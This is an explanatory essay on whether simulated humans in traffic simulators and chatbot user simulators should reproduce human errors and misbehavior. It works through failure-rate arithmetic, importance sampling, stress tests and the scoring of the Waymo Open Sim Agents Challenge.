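# Whether models of human behavior should reproduce human misbehavior

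## What does it mean for a model of people to reproduce misbehavior?

Engineers and social scientists build *human models*, computer models that imitate what people do or say, mostly for work in which using real people would be too slow, expensive or dangerous. Some human models steer the other cars in a driving simulator, some play the customer in a conversation with an AI assistant, and some fill in questionnaires in place of survey respondents. Real people misjudge distances, break rules, lose their temper and lie, so anyone who builds a human model has to decide how much of this behavior it should reproduce.

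A simulated driver who never fails to yield will always wait for a gap before turning left across oncoming traffic. A developer who tests a self-driving car only against such drivers may see it pass thousands of trials without learning what it does when someone turns across its path, as happens on real roads. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In three of them, another car turned left into the Waymo's path. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in one the driver of an SUV seems to have rammed it on purpose. According to the National Safety Council's *Improper Driving and Road Rage*, police recorded a failure to yield for 8.4 percent of the vehicles in fatal US crashes. These figures don't measure how often drivers fail to yield, because they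 leave out failures that don't cause a crash.

Some builders of traffic simulations include bad drivers. In *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), a simulated aggressive driver cut in without yielding, the self-driving software continued straight on, and the two collided. The software was the *system under test*, which is the system that evaluators judge by having it interact with the human model. The collision exposed a weakness that would not have appeared in courteous traffic. A simulation in which misbehavior is missing, or rarer than among real people, is a *sanitized simulation*. Builders can produce one on purpose or without noticing.

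### How builders make human models

Many recent models of human behavior are language models or borrow their methods. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that the output comes to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a higher numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

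*Sim agents* are simulated road users that react to the vehicle on trial. Developers commonly build them by recording real traffic and training a network to choose, in each recorded situation, the action that the real driver took. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the simplest version, called behavior cloning, which minimizes

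$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi(s_i),a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the driver did, $\pi(s_i)$ is what the model would do, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the difference. The formula doesn't distinguish good driving from bad, so the model learns whatever is in the recordings. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that these seldom include an accident. A sim agent can therefore misbehave less than real drivers do, even though nobody intended it to. Some newer sim agents divide motion into tokens and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) gives SMART as an example.

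Two cruder ways of simulating traffic misrepresent how aggressively people drive. Cars that replay a recorded drive hold their course whatever the tested car does, which amounts to extreme aggression, while cars that follow a few hand-written rules give way too readily. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition to develop simulated drivers between these extremes.

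A *user simulator* plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. A *role-play simulator* is a chat model instructed to act as a person with a certain goal. A *fine-tuned simulator*, which takes more work to make, is a language model trained on what real users wrote. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. In this test, a role-play simulator receives a written task, such as changing a flight, and discusses it with the agent. A program then checks whether the airline's database ended up in the right state.

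To make a *synthetic persona*, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person and asks it to answer or act as that person would. The description may be a demographic profile, a biography, or an interview transcript. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) adds a less readable kind of description, a learned vector of numbers that represents the person.

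### What the model is for

Developers use models of people for at least five purposes. The left-turn example and τ-bench both use one as the *environment for a test*. A model of people can also be a *training partner*. Developers now place simulated users inside the reinforcement learning loop, as *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes, so that the assistant learns its habits by talking with them. The user simulators in *MIMESIS* (2026) are made for this kind of training.

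As a *predictor*, a human model estimates what a population will do, such as how many people will reject a low offer. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used language models this way to predict 10,050 decisions that real people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation.

Human behavior can also be a *standard of comparison*, often taken directly from records. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted crashes of the sort people report to the police and found 68 percent fewer per mile for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers in the same places. Records cannot show what a person would have done in one particular emergency, so that comparison requires a model. Understanding AI reports that when a Waymo hit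 a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a human could have. Any claim of that kind depends on assumptions about the human driver, and the answer may change with whether that driver is watching the road or a phone.

The remaining job is that of a *controller*, which acts in the world. Rahmani and colleagues observe that the same single-vehicle methods are used both to drive the automated car and to simulate the traffic around it. A model that runs one red light in several thousand, because the people it copied did, may be right for the surrounding traffic but is plainly wrong for the car with a passenger in it. Montali and colleagues likewise distinguish planning a car's route, where the goals are safety, comfort and progress, from simulation, where the goal is realism.

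So the right amount of misbehavior may differ by job, and even similar jobs can need different simulators. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) argue that a simulator used for training should choose its actions as real users would, while one used for evaluation should predict how well an assistant will perform with real users. They found several instances in which one simulator beat another on the training measure but lost to it on the evaluation measure. They were not studying misbehavior, so their result does not show which jobs need it, but it does mean that builders can't safely assume a simulator suited to one job will suit another.

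### Kinds of misbehavior

Misbehavior means human conduct that falls short of a stated standard, and the standard may be a traffic code, a shop's refund policy or ordinary manners. Five grades are worth keeping apart:

- *Mistakes* are unintended: a driver misjudges a gap, a customer gives the wrong order number.
- *Uncooperativeness* is holding back information, ignoring a question, or leaving halfway through.
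- *Rule violations* are deliberate. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines a violation as "a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure".
- *Dishonesty and prejudice* include the false refund claim and the survey answer that rates a job applicant by ethnicity.
- *Malice* aims at the harm itself, as the driver of that SUV seems to have done.

The grades roughly track intention, not damage; a misjudged gap can kill.

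Traffic psychologists have long distinguished mistakes from violations. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) used the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) to ask 520 drivers how often they did various wrong things at the wheel. Statistically, the answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors, and lapses that were mostly harmless. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Reason and colleagues took this as a sign that errors come from the limits of a person's information processing, and violations from motives and social circumstances. A simulated driver with a narrow field of view or slow reactions will make errors, but it will not speed unless the model also includes a motive, such as being in a hurry.

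Later data give the distinction some support. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) pooled the studies that had also recorded vehicle speed and found that speed correlated with drivers' violation scores (r = .24) but barely with their error scores (r = −.08). Both scores correlated only weakly with self-reported accidents (r = .13 for violations and .09 for errors), though the paper shows that such correlations have to be small when accidents are so rare for any one driver.

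It is less clear how deep the distinction goes. Mattsson (2019) objects in *Network models of driver behavior* that later writers cited the two mechanisms as proved, although Reason and colleagues had offered them as a hypothesis. One kind of misbehavior may also cause the other. Speeding, for example, may make a driver miss something he should have seen. Mattsson also objects that total scores can hide differences between drivers. A hot-tempered driver who constantly commits the questionnaire's three aggressive acts, but no other violations, can get the same violation score as a careful driver who occasionally breaks many minor rules. A simulation that matched real drivers only on total violations could therefore contain the wrong kinds of drivers.

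Malice needs its own grade because most rule-breaking is not malicious. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, describes most violations as well-intentioned attempts to finish or simplify a task. It treats sabotage separately because saboteurs intend the damage. *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* explains that traffic researchers similarly distinguish aggressive violations from ordinary ones.

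Conduct at the other end of the scale is imperfect but isn't misconduct. A customer who types "flight wrong pls fix" has broken no rule and wronged nobody, and a shopper who decides not to buy is within her rights. Much of the evidence on user simulators concerns this mild end. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, to measure the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between results from simulation and results from real people. Its behavioral measures covered politeness and other points of style, how much information people gave per message, how they sought clarification, and how they reacted to the agent's errors. Only the last, which includes accusatory language, comes near misbehavior. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related criticism that simulators have "superhuman"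 knowledge, which leaves out ordinary ignorance. Such findings are good evidence that simulated users are too easy to deal with, but weak evidence about fraud or abuse, which these studies hardly measure.

### Fidelity and cleanliness

A person from the relevant population takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $p(a \mid s)$, and the model does so with probability $q(a \mid s)$. *Distributional fidelity* is how closely $q$ matches $p$ across the situations that matter. Montali and colleagues define realism in traffic this way, as a match with the full distribution of human behavior. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for text, where the situation is a prompt and the action is a reply. It separates the replies people give from the replies they would prefer to get from an assistant.

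To reproduce misbehavior, a model must match how often people misbehave, in what circumstances, and how much they differ from one another. Suppose that 2 percent of drivers fail to yield at some junction. A model that fails to yield in a random 2 percent of cases, regardless of how close the oncoming car is, has the right rate but in the wrong circumstances. A model that simulates every customer as averagely polite leaves out the rude ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that researchers have typically scored user simulators on single responses or features, not on the spread of behavior across users.

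*Normative cleanliness* compares a model with a standard instead of a population. Let $F_s$ be the set of actions that the standard forbids in situation $s$. A model is clean by that standard if the probability it gives to those actions, $q(F_s \mid s)$, is small, however often real people take them. Someone has to choose the standard, and a model that is clean by the traffic code may still often break the rules of good manners.

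Suppose real people take a forbidden action with probability $\delta = p(F_s \mid s)$, and the builder allows the model to do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $\delta \le \varepsilon$, a perfect copy of people also stays within that limit, so the builder doesn't have to choose between accuracy and the limit. If $\delta > \varepsilon$, any model that stays within the limit must differ from people by at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ in the probability of a forbidden action, and no improvement in technique can close that gap.

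With an outright ban, $\varepsilon = 0$, the natural clean model deletes the forbidden actions and scales up the rest, so that $q(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)/(1-\delta)$ for every permitted action. At the invented junction, this changes no event's probability by more than 0.02. However, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p(a \mid s)\log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)}$, is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to something people do. Which measure is more useful depends on what the system under test does in the two cases in a hundred that the model leaves out, since a small deletion can change a test's result a great deal.

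Shapira and colleagues found a similar boundary when they compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions of them that had further training such as RLHF. In multi-round games, where people bluff and retaliate, the base model predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, where people's choices are closer to the textbook solution, the further-trained versions predicted better by about four to one. The parallel is loose because the norm in that work is a game-theoretic solution or a socially approved move, not a prohibition. Still, training toward a norm seems to have reduced accuracy mainly where people depart from it.

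## How can leaving out rare misbehavior mislead a test?

Most tests in simulation are meant to estimate how often a system would fail among real people. That depends on how often people do each thing, and on how well the system copes when they do it. If $b$ stands for one kind of human behavior, such as yielding at a junction or turning across an oncoming car, then

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_b P(b)\,P(\text{failure}\mid b)$$

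*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-driving car's crash rate as its average crash probability over traffic as it occurs on real roads. *SCARCE* (2026) poses the same problem for chatbots, which is to find how likely a safety policy violation is at each turn of a conversation if a certain fraction of users are adversarial.

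A sanitized simulation leaves out misbehavior and scales up the probabilities of all other behavior to sum to 1. Suppose that people misbehave with probability $\delta$, and that the system fails with probability $g$ when they behave well and $m$ when they misbehave. The true failure rate is $(1-\delta)g+\delta m$, but the sanitized test measures $g$, which differs from the true rate by $\delta(m-g)$.

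That error can be large enough to pick the wrong winner. In this invented example, people misbehave in 1 percent of encounters:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in ordinary encounters | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Failures when people misbehave | 20% | 2% |
| True failure rate | 0.299% | 0.218% |
| Failure rate in the sanitized test | 0.1% | 0.2% |

System A's true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%, and the same sum for B gives 0.218%. B is safer, but A looks twice as safe in the sanitized test because the test leaves out the 1% of encounters where two thirds of A's failures occur. Running the test for longer would make the evaluator more confident in this incorrect ranking.

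Putting some misbehavior back may not be enough to correct the ranking either. If the simulated people misbehave in 0.5 percent of encounters, half the real rate, A still comes out ahead, at 0.200 percent against 0.209 percent. The ranking flips when the misbehavior rate reaches about 0.55 percent.

### Do real systems differ this much?

The performance of driving software seems to vary more in dangerous traffic than in ordinary traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners, the part of the software that decides where the car goes. The normalized scores of the best and worst planners differed by 0.08 in scenes from ordinary driving and by 0.58 in a set of more than 4,000 simulated crashes and near-crashes. One planner that had learned by imitating human drivers gave a smooth ride in both sets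 but crashed far more in the second, often because it braked late or not at all.

Changing the simulated drivers can also reverse a ranking of planners. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-following cars of an existing benchmark with cars trained on recorded traffic. On the benchmark's hard scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed had outscored PlanTF, a planner trained by imitation, by 75.19 points to 60.34. With the trained cars, PlanTF scored higher, by 73.41 to 67.33.

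That reversal can't be attributed to misbehavior alone. The learned cars sometimes yielded at junctions where the rule-following ones forced their way through, so the new traffic was in some ways more polite. The points also cover comfort and progress, not just collisions. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) attributes part of such shifts to the scoring, because some of the benchmark's rules penalize a planner for departing from what the recorded human did, however well it drives. The experiment still shows that the choice of human model can decide which system wins.

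A system can also influence how people behave around it. Liu and colleagues credit a car for not lingering in other drivers' blind spots, since this makes a sudden cut-in less likely. Yan, Zou and colleagues caution in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* that people may drive differently around an automated car than around one another. So $P(b)$ may differ between A and B, and an evaluator whose simulated drivers never cut in can't find out which car prevents cut-ins.

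### Why similarity scores miss the omission

The sanitized simulation in the example would score very well on most overall measures of realism. As before, $p$ is real behavior and $q$ is simulated behavior.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here that event is misbehavior, which has probability 0.01 in reality and 0 in the simulation, so the distance is $\delta=0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated failure rate therefore can't be wrong by more than one percentage point. But both true rates in the example are below a third of a percentage point, so this guarantee is useless. The problem is worse for real cars, since human drivers crash on the order of once per million miles.

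The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ takes the behaviors that occur in the simulation and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is there than in reality. Every permitted behavior is $1/(1-\delta)$ times likelier, about 1.01, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\ln(1-\delta)\approx 0.01$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ averages over what simulated people do, and since they never misbehave, misbehavior never enters the average. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which was infinite in the previous section, averages over what real people do. Yan and colleagues use this second order, with real traffic first and their simulation second, which is the safer choice for anyone worried about omissions.

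But this warning disappears if the builder gives misbehavior a tiny probability instead of zero. At one in a million, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ falls from infinity to about 0.08, which looks acceptable, yet 10,000 test encounters would have only a 1 percent chance of including even one misbehaving person.

Evaluators also compare a few features, such as speed or the distance between cars, and a simulation can match each one separately while missing a deadly combination. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility occurring together. They argue that simulators can score well on overall statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people. A better check is to take each dangerous behavior separately and compare how often, and in what circumstances, it occurs in the simulation and in reality. Yan and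 colleagues describe a roundabout where simulated cars keep the wrong distances from one another, so a failure to yield leads to a crash less often than in reality and the car being tested looks safer than it is.

### When leaving misbehavior out does no harm

The error $\delta(m-g)$ disappears when $m=g$, that is, when the system copes equally well with both kinds of behavior. A parking garage's ticket machine probably works as well for a rude driver as for a polite one. For a car or a customer service agent, the catch is that an evaluator can only establish that $m=g$ by testing the system with people who misbehave. (If the system does better with them, perhaps because it slows down around erratic drivers, the sanitized test makes it look worse than it is.)

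A test that omits misbehavior can still compare two systems correctly. If misbehavior raises both systems' failure rates by the same amount, the test underestimates both rates but still measures the difference between them accurately. Even if the errors are unequal, the test ranks the systems correctly as long as the errors are small compared with that difference.

Some tests are only about ordinary conduct. A developer may want to know whether an agent can rebook a flight for a customer who gives all the details and answers every question. For that test, $g$ is the right number, and adding angry or dishonest customers would obscure it. But $g$ is misleading when someone quotes it as the failure rate for customers in general.

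### Too much misbehavior

Suppose the simulated people in the example misbehave in 10 percent of encounters instead of 1 percent. System A now fails 2.09 percent of the time and B 0.38 percent. The ranking is correct, but A looks more than five times as bad as B when it is actually about 1.4 times as bad. A developer might reject A, or make it so cautious that it holds up traffic, because the simulation exaggerated the danger.

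Simulating too much misbehavior can also reverse a ranking. If real people misbehaved in only 0.1 percent of encounters, A would be the safer system, at 0.12 percent against 0.20 percent for B. A simulation with 1 percent misbehavior would wrongly rank B as safer. More generally, Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that an inaccurate simulation can underestimate or overestimate a car's safety.

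A simulation may exaggerate how people misbehave even if it gets the frequency right. Peng and colleagues found that two earlier methods for generating crashes produced drivers who mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas real drivers increasingly brake as the collision approaches. The car being tested may fail to avoid such a simulated driver when it would have avoided a careless human, so the simulation inflates $P(\text{failure}\mid b)$.

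### Oversampling and weighting back

Even a perfectly faithful simulation is an inefficient test, because nothing goes wrong in most encounters. In the example, an evaluator would need about 31,000 encounters with each system before the expected gap between A and B was twice its standard error. *Importance sampling* is a way to use fewer. The evaluator deliberately makes dangerous behavior more common, then multiplies each failure by a weight: the real probability of the behavior that led to it, divided by its probability in the test. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to cars that change lanes in front of an automated vehicle. As *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) writes it, with $r$ here for the probabilities used in the test, the estimate from $n$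 trials is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{failure}\mid b_i)\,\frac{p(b_i)}{r(b_i)}$$

When a trial simply ends in failure or doesn't, a 1 or a 0 takes the place of $P(\text{failure}\mid b_i)$.

If system A goes through 10,000 encounters in the simulation with 10 percent misbehavior, it should fail about 200 times in the 1,000 encounters with misbehavior and about 9 times in the 9,000 ordinary ones. Misbehavior is ten times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each of the 200 failures gets a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. Ordinary behavior is slightly too rare, so each of the 9 gets a weight of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The weighted total is 20 + 9.9 = 29.9, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.299 percent, the true rate. For system B, 20 failures with misbehavior and 18 without give 2 + 19.8 = 21.8, or 0.218 percent.

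The saving here is modest, about a third of the encounters, because both systems also fail in ordinary traffic. It can be much larger when nearly all failures come from rare behavior. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) simulated highway traffic in which other cars drove normally except at selected moments. To choose those moments, they multiplied how often real drivers make a maneuver by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash, the same product that appears inside the sum at the start of this section. They altered fewer than 2 percent of the maneuvers near the tested car.

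One of their automated cars crashed 0.046 times per 400-meter test in this traffic, or about once every 5 miles. After weighting, the estimate was one crash per 1.54 million miles. Ordinary simulation gave the same answer within the precision of the test, but needed about 6,000 times as many runs.

But weighting cannot fix a sanitized model. If the model gives a behavior zero probability, its weight is zero too, and the estimate omits any failures it causes. The real frequencies have to come from another source, and an error in them makes the estimate wrong too. If people misbehave in 2 percent of encounters, A's failure rate is 0.498 percent, even if the weighted test reports a different rate.

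The evaluator must also oversample every important type of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to rare outputs of language models, warns that if a test produces many failures of one type but few of another, those few can carry huge weights. The estimate then swings wildly or collapses, even though the test produces plenty of failures overall. Liu and Feng report a similar problem in complex traffic and say it limits many methods to short scenes with few moving objects.

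### Stress tests

Without the weights, an oversampled test is a *stress test*. It can show that a system fails and how, but the percentage of failures depends on how heavily the evaluator oversampled.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, show how arbitrary a test's crash percentage can be. They tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead, and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. These were sensor errors rather than human misbehavior, but the statistics work the same way. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. One search algorithm then made it crash in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, and another in 3.1 percent. Neither figure is the truck's failure rate, which is probably below about 0.15 percent under the assumed errors,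 given the 2,000 runs without a crash. The lower-scoring algorithm was arguably more useful because it found likelier and more varied failures, while the other tended to repeat a single pattern. The truck could physically have avoided five of the nine collisions that the lower-scoring algorithm found, and those are the ones its engineers can fix.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same open-source driving software, Autoware.Universe. The stress test covered 14 driving skills and sampled high-risk cases most densely. The software passed 6 of the 14. It hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. Because the test favored high-risk cases, this doesn't mean the software would hit 79 percent of such pedestrians on a real street.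 The weighted test gave a rate of about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times that of the average human driver.

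## Should simulated drivers crash as real drivers do?

Importance weighting gives the right failure rate only if the evaluator knows how often real people misbehave. Builders of traffic simulations therefore need a way to tell whether their simulated drivers behave like real ones, including how they crash. Many use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition that Montali and colleagues designed. Under its standard, simulated drivers are realistic if they match the whole range of real driving. Taken literally, that means they should crash as often as real drivers do, and in the same ways.

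### How the challenge scores realism

An entrant gets one second of recorded traffic and a map, and has to simulate the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, up to 128 in total. The entrant does this 32 times per scene to produce 32 different futures. One of the simulated vehicles is the self-driving car that made the recording. Its model must be separate from the model of everyone else, so that a developer could swap in new driving software without changing the model of the surrounding traffic.

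The same first second could have led to many outcomes, but the recording contains only the one that happened. The organizers therefore can't compare the simulation with the full range of real possibilities. Instead, they calculate how likely the real outcome was, judging by the 32 simulated ones:

1. They measure features of each road user's behavior in all 32 futures. The 2023 version had nine: speed, acceleration, rate of turning, change in the rate of turning, distance to the nearest object, time to collision, distance to the edge of the road, whether the road user hit anything, and whether it left the road.
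2. For each feature, they sort the simulated values into bins, which makes a histogram.
3. They find the bin that contains the real value at each moment. The share of simulated values in that bin is the likelihood of what really happened.
4. They average the likelihoods over time, then add up the features with fixed weights.

Let $h_j(x)$ be the share of simulated values of feature $j$ that fall in the same bin as $x$, and let $x_{j,t}$ be the real value at time $t$. One road user's score is then

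$$\sum_j w_j\,m_j,\qquad m_j=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log h_j(x_{j,t})\Big),\qquad \sum_j w_j=1$$

Suppose a real car spent four seconds in one speed bin and four in another, and the simulated cars spent 50 percent of their time in the first bin and 10 percent in the second. The speed likelihood is √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.22. Even simulated cars that copied the real one exactly would score √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 rather than 1, because they would spend half their time in each bin. When Montali and colleagues entered the real recordings, repeated 32 times, the recordings scored 0.765. The winning team of 2023 scored 0.517, and cars that kept their last speed and heading scored 0.238.

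The collision likelihood is simpler to calculate, because each simulated road user either hits something during a future or doesn't. If a simulated car crashes in 8 of its 32 futures, the likelihood is 8/32, or 0.25, if the real car crashed and 24/32, or 0.75, if it didn't.

The metric has changed since then. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes the 2025 version, which also checks whether vehicles ran a red light. A simulated driver who runs the light gains by it only if the real driver ran it too. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but still accepts entries to the leaderboards. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a 2025-metric score of 0.7855 for a model called SMART-R1 and 0.7145 for its own model, and attributes its shortfall mainly to the collision and off-road terms. (Scores under the 2025 metric aren't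 comparable with the 2023 ones.)

### Trimming the tail

Some entrants in 2023 tried to avoid collisions altogether. One team searched for combinations of futures without collisions, and another generated futures and discarded those with a crash. Montali and colleagues concede that people prefer traffic without collisions, but they describe removing them as trimming the tail of the distribution. They point out that distracted drivers exist and that a poor self-driving planner ought to collide with sim agents in some situations.

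They have a more specific worry about discarding crashes afterward. If the tested car pulls out too late and a simulated van hits it, the simulator might discard that future and draw another in which the van is further back. The test would then record a safe maneuver, even though the tested car had caused a crash. This is worse than leaving out a few distracted drivers, because it hides the failures that the test is meant to find.

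The challenge's organizers define realism to include rare crashes, but their metric can barely detect whether a model leaves them out. A car at 30 miles per hour covers a fifteenth of a mile in eight seconds. Liu and colleagues use a crash rate of 3 per million miles for Michigan, so a typical driver would crash in about one of every 5 million eight-second clips. The test set has 44,920 scenes, and 32 simulated futures of each come to about 1.4 million. Even with ten moving cars in every scene, perfectly realistic traffic would produce only about three crashes in the whole submission. A model that never crashed would therefore get practically the same score as one that crashed as often as people do.

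In practice, the entrants' models crashed too often. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two best models of the 2024 challenge produced collisions in 5 to 6 percent of scenes and drove off the road in 6 to 12 percent. Careless human drivers crash far too rarely to account for these collisions, so nearly all of them are mistakes by the model, and a team that removes them usually makes its traffic more realistic. The danger that Montali and colleagues describe arises when the filter also removes the few collisions that should remain.

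### A perfect driver near the bottom of the leaderboard

Daphne Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, makes the opposite objection, that the metric puts too much weight on reproducing recorded collisions, many of which never happened.

Cornelisse first objects to how the score is weighted. In the 2023 version, the collision and off-road terms each counted double, or about 18 percent of the score apiece. She says they now make up 25 percent each, while all the features that describe how a car moves make up 20 percent together. To see the effect, she took scenes with no recorded collision or off-road event, where exact copies of the real trajectories score 0.82 and a random policy scores 0.454. When she added one collision to each of the 32 copies, the score fell to 0.57. When she instead added a collision at every moment of a single copy, the score hardly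 changed.

That makes some sense, since the first model crashes every time and the second only once in 32. For estimating how often a driver crashes, the first is the worse model of a safe driver. But the metric gives a light scrape and a long series of impacts the same value, so it doesn't measure how badly a simulated driver crashes.

For her main experiment, Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenes and compared two imaginary drivers. The first reproduces the recorded trajectories exactly. The second, which she calls superhuman, does the same except that it never collides or leaves the road. The superhuman driver scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard, below models that do crash in simulation.

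The ranking needs some caution. Cornelisse's scenes came from the training data, while the leaderboard uses test scenes, and she notes that the same score would fall somewhere between the middle and the bottom of the 2024 leaderboard. Her superhuman driver is also just the recorded driving with the collision and off-road indicators set to zero, so cars that overlapped in the recordings still overlap. That is a reasonable way to isolate the two terms, but it doesn't show how a real, slightly more careful driving model would score.

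### Human error and data error

A copy of real driving without the mistakes would lose so many points because apparent mistakes are common in the recordings. In another sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2 percent of recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 percent an off-road event. Because the recordings show ordinary driving, she concludes that the collisions are almost certainly labeling errors.

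Simple arithmetic supports her on collisions. A trajectory lasts about nine seconds. Even if every road user were moving at 30 miles per hour, a collision in 4.2 percent of trajectories would mean one for every 1.8 miles traveled, well over 100,000 times the Michigan crash rate. Nearly all of these collisions must come from the way the dataset represents traffic. Sensors and software estimate each vehicle's position and size, and if they slightly overestimate a truck's width, the box that represents it may overlap the box of the car beside it.

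Waymo has corrected some of this by improving its measurements. Its *Sim Agents (v0)* page mentions a more accurate calculation of collisions and off-road events from December 2023. The company has also replaced the rectangular boxes in its collision check with capsules, which have rounded ends like real cars, so overlaps that involve only the boxes' square corners no longer count as drivers' mistakes.

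The off-road events are harder to judge. Some surely come from errors in the map, but people do clip curbs and park with two wheels on the grass. We can't use crash statistics to find out how many of the 16.3 percent are real, because people don't file police reports for driving over a curb. This uncertainty affects how to interpret the score of 0.72 in the experiment with the superhuman driver. Off-road events are about four times as common in the sample as collisions and carry the same weight, so they probably account for most of the lost points.

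Matching human behavior and matching a recording of it are different aims. A simulated driver who looks at a phone, brakes late and hits the car in front is making a human error. But one who drives through the side of a truck, because the boxes representing the two vehicles overlapped in the data, is only reproducing an error in the recording. Anyone who wants simulated drivers to match the distribution of human behavior should want to keep the first kind of crash and remove the second. Cornelisse's finding is a reason to distrust the recordings, but it leaves open whether the simulation should include the kinds of crashes real drivers have.

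Data errors could also affect how simulated drivers behave, not just how they are scored. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train sim agents with the challenge's metric as the reward. In a scene where the data contains a false collision, that reward would be higher if the simulated car collided too. Cornelisse points out that the metric also ignores timing. If the data contains one false collision early in a scene, a car that collides at every moment can score higher than one that never collides.

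The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. Cornelisse is mainly interested in judging software that will drive a car, and nobody wants human crashes for that purpose. She acknowledges that the challenge's designers set out to match a distribution and didn't offer their metric as a test of such software. She recommends treating collisions and off-road events as hard limits when simulating ordinary driving, and measuring human-likeness separately.

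Both sides can be right about this dataset, because it records thousands of collisions that never happened and very few realistic ones. A model that copies the data will crash in ways people don't, while a model that is barred from colliding won't crash at all. A builder who wants realistic crashes needs information from another source.

### The case for reliable simulated drivers

Some builders prefer simulated drivers that do exactly what the designer intended. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that this reliability matters in every kind of test. A driver built for ordinary traffic shouldn't crash, and one built to provoke near-collisions should provoke them every time. If something unintended happens in one scene in ten, engineers have to work out after each failure whether the tested car or the simulated traffic caused it.

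The agents learned by *self-play*, in which one neural network controlled all the vehicles in a scene and learned by trial and error from their interactions. Each vehicle earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost half a point for colliding or leaving the road. After training on 10,000 scenes, the agents reached their destinations 99.8 percent of the time in 10,000 new scenes. Collisions and off-road events together came to less than 0.8 percent.

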